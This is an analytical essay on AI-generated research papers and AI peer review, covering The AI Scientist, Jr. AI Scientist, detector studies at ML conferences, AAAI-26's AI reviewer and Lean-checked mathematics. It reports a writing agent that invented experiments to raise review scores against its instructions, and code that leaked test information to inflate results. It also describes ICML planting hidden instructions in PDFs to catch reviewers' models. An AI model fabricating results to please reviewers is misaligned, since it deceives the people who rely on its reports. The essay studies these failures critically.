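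The successful paper tested a method for helping a neural network handle new combinations of familiar arithmetic operations, and reported that the method did not work. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data, which makes the negative result less reliable. Suppose the network got every repeated example right, and the method raised its accuracy on new examples from 50% to 60%. The measured accuracy would rise by only about four points, from 78.5% to 82.8%.

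The workshop reviewers wanted a better explanation of why the method should work, and tests on other networks and tasks. The team's list of the reviewers' main concerns does not mention the overlap, which they could hardly have found without the code. The paper also described the method unclearly, so a reader might think it acted on the network's internal state rather than the input. One reviewer who recommended acceptance made this mistake in their summary.

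In this case, the AI reviewer was no more lenient than the human reviewers. With its usual instructions, it placed all three papers below the standard of a top conference, and the team reached the same conclusion in its own human review. After the team adjusted the instructions for a workshop, the AI reviewer passed only the paper that the workshop reviewers had favoured. Picking one of the three papers at random would have matched the workshop reviewers' choice a third of the time, so this agreement is weak evidence of good judgement.

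People have also reviewed papers from two other systems, Carl and Zochi. Yamada and colleagues, whose own system competes with both, say that people edited several sections of Carl's papers and substantially guided Zochi's work. They add that the average recommendation for each of Carl's papers was to reject, even though the track had lower standards than an ordinary workshop.

### Do newer models write better papers?

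Yamada and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers improve as newer models run it, and they take this as a strong sign that future versions will be substantially more capable. All the scores behind this trend came from the project's own reviewer.

The trend is unlikely to be chance. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores, with a reported p-value below 0.00001. An analysis of about 13 model averages, each covering only three or six papers, would give a p-value of roughly 0.006 for the same fit, so the reported calculation presumably treats each paper as a separate result. Papers by the same model are probably alike, which makes the evidence weaker than the reported p-value suggests. A p-value of 0.006 would still be fairly strong evidence that scores rise with release date.

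Higher scores could come from better research or from more persuasive writing. But the rewrites by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that changed only the wording raised scores by less than half a point on average, and the gaps between models in The AI Scientist are sometimes much larger. In an earlier version, papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged between 2.9 and 3.4 on three topics, while papers by Llama 3.1 405B averaged between 1.1 and 1.3. If wording had a similar effect on the reviewer that scored these papers, it explains only a small part of that gap.

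The team's reading of those papers provides a rough check on the AI reviewer. Both ranked Claude first and Llama last. But the team ranked GPT-4o second, while the AI reviewer's average score across the three topics was 2.70 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. The reviewer seems able to detect large differences between models, but it is less clear whether it can detect small ones.

A related claim is that papers get better when the system tries more experiments. The supporting chart shows 30 scores at each setting, but they come from only six papers, each reviewed five times. If the errors in repeated reviews of the same paper correlate at 0.8, then by the panel formula those 30 scores are equivalent to about seven independent ones.

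A different AI reviewer ranked two versions of The AI Scientist in the opposite order. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) used DeepReviewer, a model trained on structured examples of expert-style reviews, to score published papers from several systems. Ten papers from the first version of The AI Scientist averaged 3.30 out of 10, and three from the second averaged 2.75. Those three are probably the workshop submissions, in which case DeepReviewer gave no more than 3.25 to a paper that human reviewers scored at 6.33.

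This shows that the apparent direction of progress can depend on which AI reviewer does the scoring. It does not refute the trend. The three workshop papers were short reports on failures, and DeepReviewer may have judged them by the standards of a full conference paper. The two versions also differ in design, not just in the models they use.

Human experts could settle the question by scoring papers from each model without knowing which model wrote each one. Six papers from each of 13 models would make 78, about the same number as the 79 papers for which Agents4Science found experts.

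### Jr. AI Scientist

Miyai and colleagues built a research system, Jr. AI Scientist, and documented its failures in unusual detail. The system starts from a published paper and its code, as a new student might. Claude Code changes the paper's method until the results improve, then runs ablation studies, which remove or vary one part of the method at a time to see how much that part matters. The system then writes a paper and revises it three times, partly in response to AI reviews.

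The researchers ran the system on three published papers, producing six new papers from each. A researcher then chose the best of each six after checking the text, results and code. DeepReviewer gave the three chosen papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 2.75 to 4.50 for other systems' papers. All 18 papers averaged 5.30, so most of the lead did not come from selection.

The papers DeepReviewer scored highest were not always the most reliable. In one group of six, the researchers chose a paper that scored 6. Others scored 6.25 and 6.50 but contained more invented numbers and unsupported claims, so choosing by score alone would have selected a worse paper.

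The chosen papers had problems too. Miyai and colleagues compared them with the code and results and found no invented sources and no methods that misused the test data. But the papers cited irrelevant work, reported patterns that their figures did not show, and described one processing step that the final experiments had not used. Two of the three reported additional experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions explicitly prohibited this.

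These invented experiments were in the ablation studies and further analysis, not in the main results. Readers are less likely to check those parts, and the researchers warn that human reviewers might also miss such fabrications.

AI review sometimes caused the fabrication. During development, an AI reviewer would comment that a paper needed more thorough ablation studies. The writing agent could not run new experiments at that stage, and it often responded by inventing the results, which raised the review score. A human reviewer might reasonably have made the same request. The danger came from sending it to an agent that could only edit the text, and then rewarding the edit.

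Telling the agent not to invent data helped less than giving it a clear, detailed summary of the experiments the system had run. Yamada and colleagues had a similar problem with early versions of The AI Scientist, which invented tables of ablation results when they did not have the data. Explicit instructions reduced this, but neither team eliminated invented details.

Another fault involved one of the published methods, which identifies images that belong to none of a model's known categories. The usual test code processes images in batches, and each batch contains either only known categories or only unknown ones. Claude Code often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from its whole batch. Those statistics indirectly give the method information about the right answer that it would not have in real use. Running the code again would reproduce the false improvement,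 but according to Miyai and colleagues, an expert in the field would recognise the problem immediately.

The search for improvements can also produce apparent gains that are due to chance. The system may try up to 50 changes and stops when one beats the published result. If a useless change has a 10% chance of beating that result by luck, the chance of at least one false success is 65% in ten independent tries and more than 99% in 50. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their successes may be due to chance and might not carry over to other data.

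They also submitted papers by an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, which rejected them. The AI reviewers considered the work technically sound, clearly presented and thorough in its ablation studies. They objected that the improvements were small, the ideas were only moderately new, the comparisons were too few and the theory was shallow. The researchers agreed with all four objections.

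The AI reviewers were right that the papers were weak, and the small improvements they criticised are what a search would produce by luck. But none of the four objections was about misread figures or invented experiments, and the reviewers praised the ablation studies, where the newer versions contained fabrications. The researchers later checked different papers, so it is uncertain how many of the same faults the submitted ones had.

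### AI and human verdicts compared

The table includes judgements by the systems' own developers, who had access to the code but were not independent.

| Papers | AI verdict | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 79 shortlisted papers at Agents4Science | At least 4.0 out of 6 from the panel | Probably 2.4 to 3.3 on average; organisers accepted 48 |
| Agents4Science paper on human-like text | Gemini: technically flawless | Expert: experiments incomplete or results selected |
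| "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" | Valid concerns, but main shortcomings only partly identified | Developers: a coding mistake and a worse result described as an improvement |
| Three workshop papers by The AI Scientist | None good enough for a top conference, one for a workshop | Workshop reviewers favoured the same one |
| Early Jr. AI Scientist papers at Agents4Science | Sound and thorough, but too little new | Developers agreed with the criticisms |
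| Three chosen Jr. AI Scientist papers | 5.75 out of 10 from DeepReviewer | Developers: unperformed experiments in two of them |
| Higher-scoring Jr. AI Scientist papers | 6.25 and 6.50 from DeepReviewer | Developers: more invented content than in a paper scored 6 |

The AI reviewers agreed with people fairly well about whether a paper was important or ambitious enough, but they were much worse at telling whether the reported work had taken place. In the cases from The AI Scientist and Jr. AI Scientist, everyone who found coding mistakes, overlapping data or invented experiments had examined the files behind the papers. The workshop's human reviewers also missed the overlapping data, so replacing an AI reviewer with a person would not have been enough.

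Miyai and colleagues recommend developing AI reviewers that can use a paper's code and results. That would help, but it might not be enough to catch errors like the batch statistics, where the code runs correctly and the results match the paper. Miyai had co-written two of the three published papers that Jr. AI Scientist started from, and few conference reviewers know a submission's code and test methods that well.

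## What happens at ordinary conferences where both sides use AI

Agents4Science deliberately paired AI authors with AI reviewers. At most conferences, authors and reviewers each decide how much to use a model, often without telling anyone, so researchers have to infer from the text how much AI was used.

### How much of the text comes from models

In late 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that a model had written some of the reviews he received from ICLR 2026. He asked for help on social media, and the AI-detection company Pangram responded (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). It ran its detector on all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews (21%) were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

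The papers contained much less AI-generated text than the reviews. About 1% of papers were fully AI-generated, and in 9% more than half of the text was, according to daily.dev's summary of a report in *Nature*. A paper that no person had either written or reviewed would therefore be very rare. If each paper gets four reviews and the AI-generated ones are spread at random, about 61% of papers get at least one AI-generated review, but only about 1 in 500 gets four. Most likely, none of the roughly 200 fully AI-generated papers would have only AI-generated reviews.

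Pangram tested its detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. The detector labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited, so false alarms on purely human text cannot explain a figure of 21%. But the test could not cover reviews that a person wrote and ChatGPT or a later model then polished. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled such reviews as machine-written. Pangram sells detection software, and Georgantas notes that its 21% estimate is not peer-reviewed. The 21% is better evidence of how many reviews consist of machine text than of how many reviewers let a model judge the paper.

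Estimates of lighter AI use are less certain. ICML 2026 prohibited some of its reviewers from using LLMs. In an anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 77.5% of respondents from this group said they had complied, but Pangram's detector classified only 52.2% of the group's reviews as human-written. Some respondents may have hidden their use, or reviewers who complied may have been more willing to respond. The detector may also have flagged reviews edited with grammar checkers, which the rule allowed.

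### Higher scores for the same paper

In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a different detector, GPTZero, on the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. After subtracting the share of reviews it had flagged in the years before ChatGPT, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. Among reviews of the same paper, AI-assisted ones gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. When another human reviewer had given the paper the lowest possible score, the difference was 0.45.

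Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model may be more generous, or know less about the topic, than those who don't. Emi found the same pattern at ICLR 2026 and argues that reviewers must be letting the model judge the papers, because a model that only rephrased their views would leave the scores unchanged. This argument holds only if reviewers who use a model would otherwise have scored papers like everyone else.

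### Are AI-assisted reviews kinder to AI-assisted papers?

If AI reviewers favored machine-written text, much as models favor their own output in laboratory tests, that bias would be harder to correct than general leniency. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tests for this bias in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025 and ICML in 2025.

Sharma and colleagues detected AI assistance from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears once per 10,000 words in human text and ten times in machine text. If it appears four times per 10,000 words in a set of reviews, that suggests a third of the text is machine-written. The method combines such evidence across the whole vocabulary to estimate how much of each document is machine-written. They called a paper or review AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By that standard, 3.3% of papers and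 26.7% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 do suggest a preference:

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but 0.38 points more so to AI-assisted ones. The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between research areas:

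score = b₀ + b₁P + b₂R + b₃(P × R) + area + noise

P is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if the review is AI-assisted and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₃ measures the extra leniency when both are AI-assisted. The estimate was also 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.53.

The regression still compares different papers. To avoid this, Sharma and colleagues took the 10,945 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and one review written without AI, and compared the scores within each paper. AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.34 points higher on AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher on human-written ones. The difference between these gaps is 0.10 points, smaller than in the regression, with a p-value of 0.058 on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.12.

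Sharma and colleagues attribute the apparent preference to leniency towards all weak papers. To measure quality, they set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and grouped the papers by its score. When that score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews did. The difference nearly disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest group but only 2.2% of the highest, so they benefited more from the leniency.

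This explanation accounts for the 0.10 but not most of the 0.38. Among the papers the researchers sorted this way, 52% of the AI-assisted ones were in the lowest group, compared with 28% of the human-written ones. If AI-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to papers in that group and nothing to others, AI-assisted papers gain only 0.11 points more on average than human-written ones.

The rest of the 0.38 probably reflects which papers received which reviews. Comparing reviews of the same paper barely changed the estimated leniency towards human-written papers (0.24 instead of 0.25), but nearly halved it for AI-assisted ones (0.34 instead of 0.63). The AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews were therefore probably better than those that received human reviews. Reviewers may, for example, reject the worst machine-written papers in a few lines they write themselves.

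The quality groups are also rough, because about half of the variation in a single score can be personal opinion. Even within the lowest group, human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers about a point below human-written ones, so the two kinds of paper were still not equal in quality. When the researchers ran the regression separately in each group, the extra leniency was largest for middling papers, at about 0.5 points. Leniency towards weak papers would not predict that. The same-paper comparison found no significant effect in the middle groups, but each contained only about 65 AI-assisted papers, so it could easily have missed a difference of a third of a point.

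A small preference for AI-assisted papers remains possible. The main same-paper comparison included only 405 AI-assisted papers. If scores varied as much as in Russo Latona and colleagues' data, the true difference could be from about −0.06 to 0.25. The same comparison at NeurIPS gave 0.27 in 2024 and 0.15 in 2025, when the highest possible score was only 6. Neither result is significant alone, but combining the p-values from all three comparisons gives roughly 0.02 on a one-sided test. According to the main text, the NeurIPS regressions show no effect, but the appendix reports a significant one for 2025 (0.18 points, p = 0.031). Leniency towards weaker papers could explain part of these differences.

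Even 0.25 points would be small compared with the penalty AI-assisted papers already face. In the ICLR regression, human reviewers scored them 0.96 points below human-written papers. AI-assisted reviews also gave them lower scores, 4.78 compared with 5.37 for human-written papers.

The detection method may understate the effect. It relies on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text from Claude or Gemini, and it cannot distinguish a review that AI polished from one that AI wrote. Such errors mix the groups and make the differences between them look smaller.

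A human-written review might also be classified as AI-assisted because it repeats phrases from a machine-written paper. The researchers classified 31% of ICLR reviews of AI-assisted papers as AI-assisted, compared with 22% of reviews of other papers. AI-assisted papers may really receive more AI-assisted reviews, perhaps because both are more common in the same research areas, or some of these reviews may only repeat the paper's wording.

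### Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 ICLR 2025 papers. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, regardless of how human reviewers had rated them. Its scores exceeded the human ones by 2.25 points for AI-assisted papers and 1.62 for human-written ones. This difference of 0.63 is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and much larger than the 0.10 from real reviews.

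Rating compression alone can produce such a gap. A reviewer that gave every paper a 6.5 would seem a full point more lenient than people toward any group of papers that people score a point lower than the rest. In the regression for ICLR 2025, human reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.90 points below the others, so a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would show a gap of about 0.90. GPT-4o's gap was smaller, and if the 540 papers were typical, it scored AI-assisted papers about 0.3 points below human-written ones. Its gap disappeared among accepted papers, which human reviewers score much the same whether or not they are AI-assisted.

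So GPT-4o was a poor filter, but these results do not show that it favoured machine-written papers. It is also an old model, and Sharma and colleagues avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews. Later AI reviewers can do better. Georgantas's reviewer separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2026 papers fairly well, even though its scores were tightly bunched.

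Real AI-assisted reviews distinguished good papers from bad better than GPT-4o did alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers correct some of the model's leniency, for example by lowering its scores or asking it to be more critical. But many of these reviewers may have formed their own opinions and used a model only for the wording, which would have left little leniency to correct.

### From scores to decisions

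To test whether slightly higher scores changed decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers that had none. The matched papers had to share all but one of their scores and be as close as possible in topic and in the content of their reviews. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be matched with a paper whose human scores were 5, 6 and 7.

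Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of a 73.6% acceptance rate.

The rise in scores is about large enough to explain the overall effect. ICLR 2024 papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so an extra 0.14 points in one review raises the paper's average score by 0.037. Sharma and colleagues estimate that each extra point in that average raises a paper's log-odds of acceptance by 3.3. By that estimate, the odds should rise by 13%, and Russo Latona and colleagues found a rise of 13.8%.

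In the matched sample, 3.1 percentage points amount to about 80 papers. Most were probably borderline, since committees often disagree about such papers. This is therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted reviews let serious errors through.

Kim, Deng and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which avoids the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The conservative policy prohibited LLMs. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review.

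The choice of policy made almost no difference to outcomes. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7.7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because they were longer.

The result is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI on judgement, because many reviewers broke the rules. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The detector classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 37.0% under the permissive one, a difference of only 15 percentage points. If AI assistance raised the score of each assisted review by 0.14 points, the average scores under the two policies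 would differ by only 0.02.

Reported use differed much more, at 22.5% versus 91.5%. If the survey is more accurate, using a model to help read papers and polish text probably has little effect on scores. The higher scores at ICLR would then come from reviewers who let the model judge the paper, or who were more generous to begin with. The averages could also hide an effect on AI-assisted papers, since these are a small share of submissions. Sharma and colleagues had warned that matching such papers with reviewers who use AI could let more weak ones through.

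Other evidence suggests that AI-written reviews are less informative to decision-makers than human ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compared scores for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one fully AI-generated review and one other review. The average human score predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.82. The average AI score did worse, at 0.71, but still much better than chance. The human scores had an advantage because a typical paper had more of them to average, and they also helped determine the decisions.

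In the same comparison, AI reviews of different papers were slightly more alike in wording and content than other reviews. The similarity was more obvious when AI review agents assessed 60 papers under controlled conditions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Such generic questions are unlikely to help an area chair choose between papers.

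Area chairs also use models. Sharma and colleagues classified about 49% of the ICLR 2025 meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews and recommend a decision, as AI-assisted. Among papers with the same average score and spread of scores, those with an AI-assisted meta-review had 24% higher odds of acceptance. The reported confidence interval is about ten times narrower than a sample of 19,000 papers should give, but the association would remain significant with a wider one. It may not be causal, because area chairs may find it easier to let a model summarise the case for acceptance, and so write rejections themselves.

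GPT-4o was strict in the area chair's role. It read the reviews of 230 papers and recommended accepting 44, all of which were among the 107 that ICLR had accepted. As a reviewer, the same model had given almost every paper a passing score, so its leniency depended heavily on the task.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one review labelled as AI-generated alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes the system, which was built on GPT-5 and examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits.

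The reviews contained no score or recommendation, so they could affect decisions only by persuading people. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Nearly half (46.6%) thought it had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but about as many (49.4%) thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught.

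On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. They also found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. Authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

The size of these differences is uncertain because different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the combined averages would favour AI reviews by 0.37 points even though nobody preferred them. The separate results for each group avoid this problem, but respondents also chose whether to take part, and the 575 author responses about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of those reviews.

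An author can prefer a review for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as useful suggestions for the next draft, so the survey cannot show whether the AI reviews stopped papers with serious flaws. The conference's decisions cannot show this either, because every paper received an AI review and there was no comparison group. The organisers could have hidden the AI reviews of a random tenth of papers from the committee, then compared the decisions for the two groups and checked the accepted papers for errors.

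The project's benchmark gives better evidence on error detection. The researchers had GPT-5.4 plant 783 weaknesses in copies of 120 papers from AAAI-25. They then compared the conference's review system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Type of weakness | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and claimed contribution) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
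| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All types | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages helped the system catch weaknesses of every type, but the final review left out some that earlier stages had found. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the weaknesses in significance, while the final review mentioned only 45%.

As in other tests that use planted errors, real errors may be harder to find. Another model judged whether each review had caught the weakness, and the published detection rates do not include false alarms. However, the system rarely invented sources. The researchers checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 conference reviews and found one error, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

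### Banning AI reviews at ICML 2026

ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. ICML 2026 punished reviewers who used LLMs after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a reviewer responsible for each paper had broken this agreement.

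The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for a model to include two particular phrases in its review, rather than rely on an ordinary AI detector. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation in the whole conference at 0.0001.

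The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review in return for submitting papers. The 497 rejected papers were the submissions tied to them. The other 108 had no such tie to an active submission, so their violations led to no rejections. The organisers' first announcement wrongly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and they corrected it on 26 March.

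The method probably caught only a minority of violations. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the method works only if the reviewer gives the model the PDF, and a reviewer could delete the phrases afterwards. If everyone who asked for the no-LLM policy got it, about 3,200 to 11,600 main-track reviewers worked under it, depending on how many reviewers without a preference were assigned to it. The 506 reviewers caught would then be 4% to 16% of that group, while 22.5% admitted a violation in the survey.

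Ben Recht, who writes the blog argmin, calls the exercise absurd in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. He points out that only 74 of 500 reviewers answered the survey behind the two policies, and he expects reviewers to check for watermarks next year. His larger objection is that acceptance at such conferences is already close to arbitrary. He argues that more rules and procedures make reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to LLMs. He wrongly writes of 800 rejected papers out of 33,000; 795 was the number of flagged reviews, and Kim, Deng and colleagues count 24,661 submissions.

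Agarwal and colleagues defend the rejections as a matter of trust. The reviewers had agreed to the rule, and the organisers did not assign it to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. They say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

That defence has some merit, since authors who required a review without LLMs were entitled to one. But the rejections did not help select better papers. ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. The randomised experiment also found that the choice between the two policies hardly affected decisions, so trust and authors' consent are better reasons for enforcing the ban than the quality of accepted papers.

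## Reviews backed by proofs, rerun experiments or an opposing argument

At these conferences, AI reviews depended mostly on how a model read the paper. Reviews that use other kinds of evidence depend less on how persuasive the paper is. A computer can check a proof step by step, and a reviewer who has the code can rerun an experiment. Where neither is possible, a second model can at least argue against the first.

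### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and their sum as 2(k + m). Lean accepts this proof because each step follows from the definitions and the rules of arithmetic. If the author writes 2(k − m) by mistake, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the surrounding text is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models on open mathematical problems, requires Lean proofs because it found that other ways of grading such answers sometimes accepted wrong answers and sometimes rejected correct ones.

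The guarantee covers only the formal statement in the file. If the file defines "even" so loosely that every whole number counts as even, the proof still passes but establishes nothing about even numbers.

A reader in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* pointed out a mistake of this kind in a formal problem published by OpenAI. A line meant to define a second function, g(x) = bx + a, defined f(x) instead. Suppose such a problem also states that f(x) = ax + b and that a and b are different. Setting x = 0 gives a = b, so the assumptions contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. OpenAI conceded that the typo had made the problem much easier, but the proof was still valid for the statement as written.

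A reviewer of a formal proof therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but can leave the proof to the computer, which can save a lot of work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page AI-written paper about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room for the kind of mistake in OpenAI's earlier problem.

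### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The zeta paper was one of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. An unreleased internal model produced most of the work. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which leaves roughly 216 without a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of those could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

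Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, some to repair proofs and one to update a citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

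Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is a minimum, since few people could have read much of the collection in a day. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. In late November, Infobae reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof.

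The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If the model produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the problems it failed to solve, the collection would contain about 37 wrong results. If Lean kept them out of the formalised group, they would make up about 17% of the 216 results that weren't formalised. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on, which would help outsiders estimate how many results are wrong.

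Errors can also spread between papers, as the sign error did. The release includes a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the paper depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at that point. If either result is wrong, a reviewer who checked only the 62 pages could find every step correct and still approve a false theorem.

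Reviewers who judge these papers by their text could also throw away sound work. The mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and getting an answer that called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That was almost certainly wrong if it referred to the zeta result, which has a Lean proof that others have rechecked. It may have been right if it referred to a result without a Lean proof, but the model's answer alone could not settle the matter.

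### When the proof and the paper differ

A correct formal proof does not make the accompanying paper correct. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, mathematicians reading the paper are studying a proof that Lean has not checked.

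The same question applies to the October release. Four days after it appeared, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Checking the statements is a much smaller job than checking the proofs, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the field.

A proof checker also does not show whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped formalise the proofs of ten earlier results in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A reviewer who knew the literature could have caught such a problem, which Lean does not check for.

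Reviewers cannot check a proof they have no access to. In late October, OpenAI claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Running the paper's code

Reviewers can test some claims in experimental papers by running the code, although these papers have no equivalent of Lean. The audit study that Liu and colleagues cite suggests that access to the material behind a paper matters a lot.

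*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI reviewer that extracts each claim from a paper and collects evidence about it. Separate agents search the literature, redo derivations, compare the code with the paper's description, and check whether the experiments could support the conclusions. Another agent runs the code where possible. It may fix software problems, such as a missing package, but may not change the experiment. A result counts as evidence about a claim only if it comes from the same data, measure and model. The reviewer then labels each claim supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and leaves the decision about the paper to people.

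The researchers tested it on claims from 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated. Human annotators had labelled the claims in advance.

| System | Flawed or questionable claims labelled as supported | Sound claims labelled as supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one call | 29.6% | 76.8% |
| DeepReviewer 2.0 | 23.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% |

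FactReview endorsed about as many sound claims as the single call did but less than a quarter as many bad ones, so it was better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. On the AI-generated papers, its rate of endorsing bad claims was 10.5 points lower than Codex's. The test may favour FactReview somewhat because the annotators started from a list of claims that its software had extracted, although they removed bad entries and added missing ones.

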